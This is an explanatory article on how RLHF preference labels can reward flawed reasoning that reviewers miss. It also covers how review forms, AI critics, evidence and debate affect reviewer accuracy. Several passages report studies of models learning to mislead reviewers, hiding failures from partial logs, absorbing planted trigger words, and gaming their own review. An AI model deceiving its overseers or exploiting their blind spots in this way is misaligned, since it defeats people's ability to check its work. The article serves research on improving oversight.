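# How flawed reasoning that human reviewers approve becomes a reward in training from human feedback

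## How a reviewer's approval becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People can still pick the better of two answers, which is usually easier than writing a good one themselves. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. OpenAI established the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

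RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages that turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Post-training also includes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that relies on automatic checks, such as the known answer to a maths problem. Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data among the post-training data. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other models.

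The people doing the comparing sometimes approve an answer whose reasoning is wrong. Training can then make answers like it more common.

### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose a user asks a model how often two pumps will both fail in the same year. According to the prompt, each pump fails in 1% of years, and half of that risk comes from a power supply they share. The model multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and reports that both pumps will fail in 1 year out of 10,000.

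The multiplication is right. But multiplying the two probabilities is only valid if the pumps fail independently of each other, and the prompt has already ruled that out. Half of 1% is 0.5%, so in 0.5% of years the shared supply goes down and takes both pumps with it. That alone is 1 year in 200. The pumps can also break separately in the same year, which adds very little:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx 0.005 + (0.005 \times 0.005) = 0.005025$$

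So the true figure is about 1 in 200, some 50 times higher than the one in the answer.

This is an assumption-level error, a false or unjustified premise from which the later steps follow correctly. If the model had written 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001, anyone with a calculator could have caught the mistake by checking that line. But the independence assumption may not be stated anywhere in the answer, so to find it a reader has to go back to the prompt, notice that the answer doesn't account for the power supply, and know why that matters.

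The answer with the slip is closer to the truth. It gives 1 in 1,000, which is too low by a factor of 5, while the tidy answer is too low by a factor of 50. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will reasonably pick the worse estimate.

### From a comparison to a score

The pipeline begins with a model that its developer has already trained to answer questions, using examples of good answers. Four steps follow.

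1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. A reviewer (many papers say annotator, rater or labeller) compares the answers and picks one. The record of that pick is a preference label.
3. The developer uses the labels to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the starting model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number for any answer.
4. The developer trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the starting model.

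According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the last step of training. In that step, the reward model replaces the reviewers and scores answers that no person has read.

Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

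Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a reviewer prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so no particular score marks an answer as correct.

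The developer then adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the labels:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the reviewer chose and $y_r$ the one the reviewer rejected. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 reviewers compare the tidy pump answer with a correct one that takes a paragraph to explain the shared supply, and 70 of them pick the tidy one. The best fit is the score gap at which $\sigma$ equals 0.7, which is about 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. A reward model that reaches this gap has done its job perfectly. The formula has no term for pumps or for truth.

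With the reward model fixed, the policy's training has the following objective, here in the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over possible answers to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's distribution. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average score of the answers the policy writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the KL penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. Many texts, including Lambert's, multiply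 the penalty by $\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in those texts means less movement.

The penalty keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from all becoming the same. It offers little protection against a flaw the starting model already has, because it grows with the policy's distance from that model. If the starting model gives the tidy pump answer 40% of the time, raising that to 80% adds about 0.33 units of KL, whereas raising it from 1% to 80% would add about 3.2.

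Developers can also train on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy under this objective determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so a developer can write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts those probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the preference labels. This makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model.

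DPO uses the same labels, so it inherits whatever is wrong with them.

### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which answer the reviewer preferred, but not why. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. Both pump answers are wrong, for example, but a reviewer who prefers the one without an arithmetic error gives it the same label that a sound answer would have received.

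Training also discards some of what the reviewer does express. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, reviewers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, but training used only which answer they preferred. The strength of a preference shows how much better the reviewer found an answer, but not why. Meta used it to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

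Standard RLHF also gives the whole answer a single score, and that score rewards the false premise along with the correct multiplication that relies on it.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, set up an experiment that makes it easy to measure how the reason for a reviewer's choice is lost. They trained a model so that, on prompts containing a certain phrase, its good answers tended to include the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1, in place of human reviewers, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the other did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. With human reviewers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

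When two answers differed in little besides the word "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer containing "AI" in 77% of closely matched pairs. Similarly, after training with DPO, the reward implied by the policy's probabilities was higher for the answer containing "AI" 74% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted the link between quality and the keyword, so their results don't show how often such links arise naturally. But the mechanism can also operate on ordinary questions. In many of these, the events are independent, so a short answer that multiplies their probabilities is correct and reviewers should prefer it. The pump answer looks just like those answers. Each label in its favour reinforces a pattern that is usually sound, and the reward model has no record of whether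 the reviewer checked that the events were independent.

### Correctness, judgement and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a reviewer judges it correct, and what reward it receives in training. In one experiment, a model wrote programs, and each quantity had its own test.

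| | Programming task of Wen and colleagues | Pump answer "1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual correctness | The program passes every unit test for the problem, 34 on average | Wrong by a factor of 50 |
| Reviewer's judgement | A student decides within 10 minutes whether the program is correct | Correct, for a reviewer who checks only the multiplication |
| Training reward | The program passes the two simplest unit tests | High, if similar answers have won their comparisons |

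The usual stand-in for actual correctness is a gold label, the best available judgement of whether an output is correct. It may come from a proof checker, a full set of tests or experts with no time limit. Gold labels cost too much to collect for every output in a large training run, so developers use quick reviews instead, and then a model that predicts those reviews.

Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward after observing that their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched the reviewers' judgements fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. The programs' actual correctness correlated less well with those judgements, at 0.49.

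A reward model predicts how reviewers would judge an output, and the reward it gives can be wrong in two ways. First, the model may mispredict the reviewers and give a high score to gibberish that any of them would reject. People who look at the resulting model can see that something is off. Second, the reward model may predict the reviewers perfectly when the reviewers are mistaken about the answer. When a reviewer accepts a flawed output as sound (a false positive), a more accurate reward model reproduces the mistake more closely, and similar reviewers who do a final check in the same way are likely to pass it again.

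### Why this is neither random error nor deception

Some wrong labels are accidents, such as when a tired reviewer clicks on the wrong answer. Most other reviewers don't make the same slip, so with enough labels these accidents largely cancel out. Collecting more labels doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers tend to make in the same direction. For example, reviewers who check the arithmetic but not the premises will repeatedly lean towards the tidy pump answer.

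Shapira and colleagues analyse a related bias, reviewers' preference for answers that agree with a mistaken user. They assume unlimited comparisons, which removes sampling noise, and find that the learned reward can still pick up the bias. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers under the same conditions would only estimate that bias more precisely.

The problem can arise even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. A model might multiply the two probabilities simply because textbook exercises usually work that way. When reviewers approve, answers of that sort score well, and training makes them more likely. This happens whether or not the model has detected the error or predicted that reviewers will miss it.

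Wen and colleagues used ordinary prompts and an ordinary RLHF set-up, and looked for misleading outputs that no developer had intended. Earlier researchers had mostly studied misleading behaviour they induced deliberately, for example by instructing a model to deceive people or by training it to write flawed code whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A method that reads a model's internal activations had detected the deliberately planted flaws nearly perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing gets 50%, but it did no better than chance on the unintended errors in Wen and colleagues' models.

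## Setting the review task: what reviewers see, check and record

Whether reviewers notice the independence assumption in the pump answer depends partly on decisions the developer makes before they read it. The developer decides what material reviewers get, who they are, how long they have, whether they judge whole answers or single steps, which verdicts they can give, and whether they must explain those verdicts. For each of these decisions, the cheaper option is usually the one that lets a hidden flaw through.

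### How much of the situation the reviewer sees

Suppose the shared power supply is mentioned only on page 40 of a manual the user attached, and the developer shows reviewers only the question and the answers. The tidy answer will then look right even to experienced engineers, however carefully they read it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how reviews like these affect training. In its main example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the reviewer sees only a log of the output. The second installation fails in two separate runs. In one run, the log shows the error. In the other, the agent used a command that discards error messages, so the log shows nothing about that installation. A reviewer reading this log can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

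Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 (it's just as broken and harder to repair), and no attempt 0. A reviewer who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt values it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3. This is higher than −5, so under the Bradley-Terry model the reviewer picks the hidden failure over the visible one 88% of the time, although it is the worse outcome. The reviewer favors the silent log until they are more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

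In general, let $s$ be everything that happened, $O(s)$ the part the reviewer sees, and $G(s)$ the true value. The reviewer forms a belief $B$ about what lies behind the visible part, and judges the run by its expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always produce the same view, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. The policy then learns to make the visible part look good. DPO has the same problem.

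Lang and colleagues also proved that this can go wrong in two ways. When neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best to reviewers is best on both measures, moving from the first to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value. Reviewers then either overestimate the policy more than before, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less while true value falls, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

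Suspicion helps only up to a point, because it can lead to overjustification. In a second installation example, a successful install leaves nothing in the log, so a sceptical reviewer suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that nobody wants, because they prove it did the work. Reviewers who distrust every unstated step in a pump answer could similarly end up rewarding pages of justification.

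The direct remedy is to show reviewers everything the answer depends on. But *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that people may lack the time and capacity to assess an agent's full run, so they judge from a partial view anyway. A reviewer with five minutes to check a 300-page manual is in much the same position as one without the manual. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to reviewers who can see the present situation but can't predict how the advice will turn out.

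Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive reviews of the full material with many cheap partial ones, or letting reviewers question the model about what they can't see. They also tried adjusting the training to account for what the reviewer could see. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF never produced the best policy, while the adjusted version produced it in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. The adjustment requires knowing exactly what the reviewer believes after seeing each log, which no developer knows for real reviewers.

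### Who reviews, and for how long

Specialists cost more than general reviewers, but they are more likely to know why a shared supply matters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent reviews for each of about 40,000 pairs of answers. Reviewers of science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, and reviewers of code needed experience as software engineers. They could check facts with a search engine but not a language model.

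Agreement in the finished data is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But Wang and colleagues had kept only the three reviews of each pair that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. They attribute part of the score to this filtering, which removes careless reviews but can also remove the review from the one engineer in five who noticed the power supply.

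Proof grading gives a better idea of what experts miss, because a proof can look convincing and still fail on one subtle step. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. In four weeks the judges graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models, with the official solution alongside where one was available. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently at rate $p$, then

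$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%.

Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, so clearer instructions couldn't resolve them. This allows a rougher calculation, which assumes that every disagreement was a missed error and that judges never rejected a sound proof. Since 57% of the labels in the corpus are "incorrect", judges would have accepted about 8% of the flawed proofs (the false positive rate), and about 12% of the proofs they accepted would be flawed (the flawed share). Both calculations assume that judges miss errors independently. If nearly all judges miss certain errors, two judges will agree on the wrong verdict and the true rates are higher.

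### Whole answers, steps and premises

Reviewing an answer as a whole is faster than reviewing each step, and it suits qualities like tone that don't belong to any single step. Step-by-step review records where the reasoning went wrong.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read every proof in *AdvancedMathBench* to the end, because proofs by language models often contain a minor slip before the fatal error. Stopping at the first error is the quickest way to review steps, but it would have missed those later errors. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction fixes. The pump answer that reaches 0.001 by multiplying shows the problem with stopping early. A reviewer who stops at the first visible error records the arithmetic slip, and correcting it produces the tidy answer, which is further from the truth.

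Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, gave evaluators a list of fallacies to tag in the text:

- proof by example
- proposal without verification
- invented facts
- circular reasoning
- solution by trial and error
- calculation mistakes
- any other wrong logical conclusion

A list like this reminds evaluators what to look for and makes the errors countable. This one has no entry for unsupported assumptions, so evaluators would have to put them under another heading.

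*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) instead used a marking scheme for each problem. A language model drafted the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The graders treated the scheme as a guide, so a valid proof by another route could still earn full marks. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

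All the graders in this table are people.

| Project | Graders | Proofs | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad-level judges | 5,062 | Correct or incorrect, with a short reason; they could also flag uncertainty or abstain |
| Kong and colleagues | Experts with PhD-level training | 888 | A full analysis, the steps with recoverable errors, the first fatal step, suggested corrections |
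| Mahdavi and colleagues | Evaluators using the fallacy list | 90 | Tagged passages, a grade from 1 to 4, a final comment |
| Ma and colleagues | Five experts with competition experience | 435 | A score from 0 to 7, guided by a marking scheme |

None of these designs fully deals with the pump error. Tags and step numbers attach to text, but the independence assumption may not appear in the text. A reviewer can mark the multiplication as the faulty step only after thinking of the assumption it needs.

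### When both answers are flawed

Another answer might take the shared supply into account and correctly get 0.005, but then convert this to 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200. That answer would be off by a factor of 10, while the tidy one is off by a factor of 50.

Suppose a reviewer notices the visible slip with probability $v$ and the hidden assumption with probability $h$, independently. A reviewer who notices only one flaw picks the other answer. A reviewer who notices both flaws or neither, and has to choose, picks at random. Then

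$$P(\text{tidy answer wins}) = v(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[vh + (1-v)(1-h)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{v-h}{2}$$

If reviewers notice the slip 90% of the time and the assumption 20% of the time, the tidy answer wins 85% of comparisons. The formula has no term for how serious either flaw is. A forced choice between two flawed answers therefore rewards the one whose flaw is harder to see. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the tidy answer about 1.7 points higher.

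A "both fail" option does little to fix the problem when each comparison has a single reviewer. The reviewer notices both flaws in 18% of comparisons, and those drop out. The tidy answer now wins 93% of the rest, because reviewers who saw both flaws no longer choose between the answers.

The option works better when several people review each pair and one objection is enough to discard it. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any reviewer voted "neither response is valid". With the numbers above, three independent reviewers would discard the pair 45% of the time, and five would discard it 63% of the time. The engineer who noticed the supply can then remove the pair alone, whereas an unusual preference might have been discarded as an outlier.

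Other instructions on the same form could still favour the tidy answer. Reviewers who considered two answers tied had to lean towards the shorter one, so a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with either the tidy answer or a longer correct one would pick the tidy one. The form also had a checkbox for answers that should have addressed a false premise in the user's prompt, but the pump answer's false premise is in the answer itself.

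*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) had three senior scholars compare models' answers to 150 questions, using a framework of Islamic ethics, and recorded "both fail" separately from "tie". In one comparison between two models, 14.4% of the judgments were "both fail" and 19.8% were ties, so a forced choice would have turned about a third of the judgments into preferences that the scholars didn't have. However, the scholars often disagreed about individual questions, and their overall kappa was only 0.142.

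Sencar and colleagues avoided this problem in their training data. Experts labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and every training pair combined a satisfactory answer with an unacceptable one, never two unacceptable ones. This required expert labour, since in 91% of the pairs the preferred answer came from an expert.

Reviewers should be able to record "cannot judge" separately from "both bad". In the human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), reviewers saw the reference answer and could choose "both bad / cannot judge" as a single label. These cases need different follow-up, because someone should write a better answer if both are bad, while someone else should review the answers if the first reviewer can't tell.

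Reviewers can use any of these options to skip hard work, and the pairs they skip may be the ones with subtle flaws, leaving the reward model with the fewest labels on the pairs it most needs to learn from. But a label from a reviewer with no real view is of little use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding or downweighting choices made only because the task demands one, and suggests looking for them by repeating the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. "Slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones.

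Asking a reviewer the same question again won't expose a hidden assumption, because a reviewer who missed it the first time will probably miss it again. Uncertainty flags also miss some errors. Judges in the Open Proof Corpus flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, while their estimated error rate was 5%. Even if every flagged verdict was wrong, at least two in five errors were in unflagged verdicts.

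### Verdicts with reasons

Reviewers can record only a verdict quickly, and it is easy to train on. Writing a reason as well takes longer, and standard training ignores the reason, but anyone who checks the label later can use it to see whether the reviewer thought about the premise. Wang and colleagues asked for one or two sentences explaining each preference.

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from automatic graders. Kong and colleagues had language models judge the 888 proofs that their experts had already graded. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% when a rejection also needed an adequate reason to count. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, which the verdicts alone would not have shown. The gap may be quite different for human reviewers.

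Graders also have to decide how much a gap matters. Dekoninck and colleagues let their human judges pass a proof with a small, easily fixed calculation mistake. But if a proof skipped a step by calling it trivial when it wasn't obvious, the judges had to assume that the model couldn't derive it.

Automatic graders can be much more lenient. Ma and colleagues built a grader called ProofGrader and inspected 50 solutions on which some of its runs differed from the human score by two points or more. It often treated fatal logical errors as minor gaps in justification, and it gave credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even when their central claims were false. It marked good proofs too harshly about as often. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in a single pass, separated correct from incorrect proofs fairly well but over-scored weak and partly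 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' harder set, though all the models in these studies now have successors.

Ma and colleagues found that an automatic grader's accuracy depended most on the language model behind it. Of the supporting materials they tried, a marking scheme (a list of specific things to check) helped most. With no supporting material, their grader built on OpenAI's o3 model missed the expert score by 1.7 points on average. A reference solution reduced the error to 1.3 points, a marking scheme to 1.1, and both together to just under 1. This doesn't show that people would benefit in the same way, but it's a reason to try giving human reviewers a marking scheme too.

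### A review form for the pump answer

Here is a possible form for the pump question. The reviewer can see the prompt and any attached material, and completes the first four steps for each answer before comparing the answers.

1. Write down the answer's main claim.
2. List each assumption the claim needs, including any that the answer doesn't state. Mark it *given* (the prompt or source supplies it), *justified* (there is a good reason to accept it) or *unsupported*. An assumption that the prompt contradicts counts as unsupported. Then say what changes if the assumption fails.
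3. List any other errors. Mark every error and unsupported assumption fatal or recoverable, and note the first fatal one.
4. Mark the answer sound, flawed or "cannot judge", and give the deciding reason in a sentence or two.
5. Choose the better answer, "tie", "both fail" or "cannot judge". An answer with a fatal error can't win.

For the tidy answer, step 2 might look like this:

| Assumption | Status | What changes if it fails |
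|---|---|---|
| Each pump fails in 1% of years | Given | At 2%, the same method would give 1 in 2,500 |
| The pumps fail independently | Unsupported: half of each pump's risk comes from a supply they share | The estimate goes from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200 |
| "In the same year" includes failures months apart | Justified by the wording of the question | If the user means that both pumps are down at once, the answer also needs repair times |

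The reviewer would then mark the answer as flawed and name the multiplication as the first fatal step, because it requires independence. The reviewer has just recorded in the last column that the estimate changes by a factor of 50, so it would be hard to dismiss the problem as a missing detail.

Even with the form, a reviewer who doesn't think of independence will leave out the second row and approve the answer, and the mistake will have more documentation behind it. A developer could fill in some rows beforehand, as with a marking scheme, but this only catches assumptions the developer has already thought of. Reviewers might also become too strict and reject good answers over harmless omissions, or favour answers that open with a page of disclaimers, which would be overjustification again.

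The form also takes time. If a quick comparison takes two minutes and the form takes ten, reviewers produce a fifth as many labels on the same budget. A developer might use the form only for a random sample of pairs and for questions where a wrong premise would cause serious harm.

The form needs testing before anyone relies on it. A trial could mix sound answers with answers whose flaws experts already know, then randomly assign reviewers to use the form or make a plain comparison. It would measure how often reviewers approve flawed answers (the false positive rate), how often they reject sound ones, and how many minutes they spend. A third group should make the plain comparison with as much time as the form takes, because otherwise any improvement might come from the extra time alone.

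## Giving reviewers critics, evidence or debate

When a review form isn't enough, developers can give reviewers help from another AI model. The model can criticise the answer, gather evidence about it, or debate it with a second model while the reviewer judges. Each of these methods has made reviewers more accurate in some experiments, but each can also lead them to the wrong verdict.

### Critics

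In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then comments on specific passages of the answer.

The people who rate critiques face the usual problem of RLHF, since they may not know whether a critique is right or what it missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around this by planting bugs:

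1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found it every time, the contractor was supposed to try a trickier bug.
3. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should find.
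4. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the critic to score highly on it.

Critics that learned only from unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

Contractors also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mostly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the software libraries the code used.

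The researchers then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

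The 24% applies only to answers the critic flagged, not to all "flawless" answers. If the critic had flagged one answer in four, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that second reviewers found without help, but with only a quarter as many answers to review. The 24% may also include answers that contractors marked as flawed because they believed a false critique. The 6% leaves out flaws that both reviewers missed, which an audit has to estimate from the overlap between two independent reviews.

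CriticGPT often invented bugs. It invented fewer than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, but many more than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and they made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. They started from a critique written by CriticGPT and often deleted its comments, but less often added their own. This suggests that people are better at removing a critic's false alarms than at finding what it missed.

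Training can also teach a critic to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs by rewarding it for matching experts' scores. The model could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if the flaw it described didn't exist. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on this check. The average quality of the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1 with no loss of scoring accuracy, though the second model also measured that quality.

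### What has replaced CriticGPT

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, can read a project's entire codebase and run the code. By December 2025 it was checking every proposed code change at OpenAI, and engineers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments.

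Trębacz and colleagues chose to let this reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They recommend the opposite trade-off for automatic checks during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. A critic that helps people label training data has to limit both kinds of error, because false alarms waste the labelers' time and a flaw it misses may earn a reward.

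In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, an automatic process replaced the human graders who labelled proofs. It generated many analyses of each proof, then ran further checks on any flaws they reported. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they confirmed no flaws, the proof got full marks.

Kong and colleagues also use repeated checks, and accept a proof only if it passes all eight. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs their system rejected from 77% to 85%, and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81% to 79%. But as with human reviewers, repeating a check doesn't help when the critic overlooks the same assumption every time.

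In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had started to rely on the code reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code is safe. The same model writes much of the code it reviews, so it could learn to write code that passes its own review. The reviewer's false alarms aren't always easy to recognise. Trębacz recalled rejecting comments and then finding, after an hour of investigation, that they were right.

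### Evidence, with or without a verdict

A model can also gather evidence and leave the judgement to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the gold labels. The reviewers were online workers with no special training in fact-checking, and they could search the web themselves.

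The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

Single reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and the AI alone 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for majority votes. Sending just those sentences to reviewers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the reviewers also saw the AI's search results and quotes, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

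This arrangement leaves 1,638 sentences to the AI alone. The published figures imply that it got about 125 of them wrong, roughly three-quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. No reviewer would see those sentences, so giving reviewers evidence can't help them catch an assumption that the AI consistently overlooks.

Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of reviewers different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group no help, to find out which kind of help worked best. Only search results with quotes significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table shows how often individual reviewers were right.

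| What reviewers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other two columns) | 69.8% |

Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to over-rely on it, following the verdict whether it was right or wrong. They were judging the sentences on which the AI was least reliable, so its mistakes cancelled most of what they gained from its correct verdicts.

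Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which over-reliance was often a trade-off, because agreeing takes less effort than checking. A verdict gives the reviewer something to agree with, and the reasoning can make it seem already checked. A reviewer who sees only quotes still has to decide what they show. Showing the verdict alone, without reasoning or a confidence score, didn't cause significant over-reliance.

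Warnings and bonus pay didn't stop reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from relying on it too much. The screen told reviewers in several places that the AI could be wrong, and some could double their pay for the hour by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

The benefit of evidence disappeared as reviewers gained practice. In a later round, single reviewers without help were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made reviewers less accurate. Perhaps practised reviewers could find the evidence themselves but could still be misled by a wrong verdict, though the study didn't test this.

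Practice may also explain part of the difference between the 91.3% reached by reviewers who saw quotes and the 89.3% reached by unassisted reviewers. The reviewers who saw quotes worked later, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. In the final round, practised reviewers reached 90.3% without help when the researchers again sent them only the difficult sentences.

Earlier verdicts can sway model judges too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave model judges information about previous attempts, including a previous score. On data with human labels, this stopped 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

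### Debate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. In each debate, a proposer model writes an answer and defends it, while a critic model agrees or disagrees with the answer and argues for that position. The judge, which is also a model, not a person, then decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

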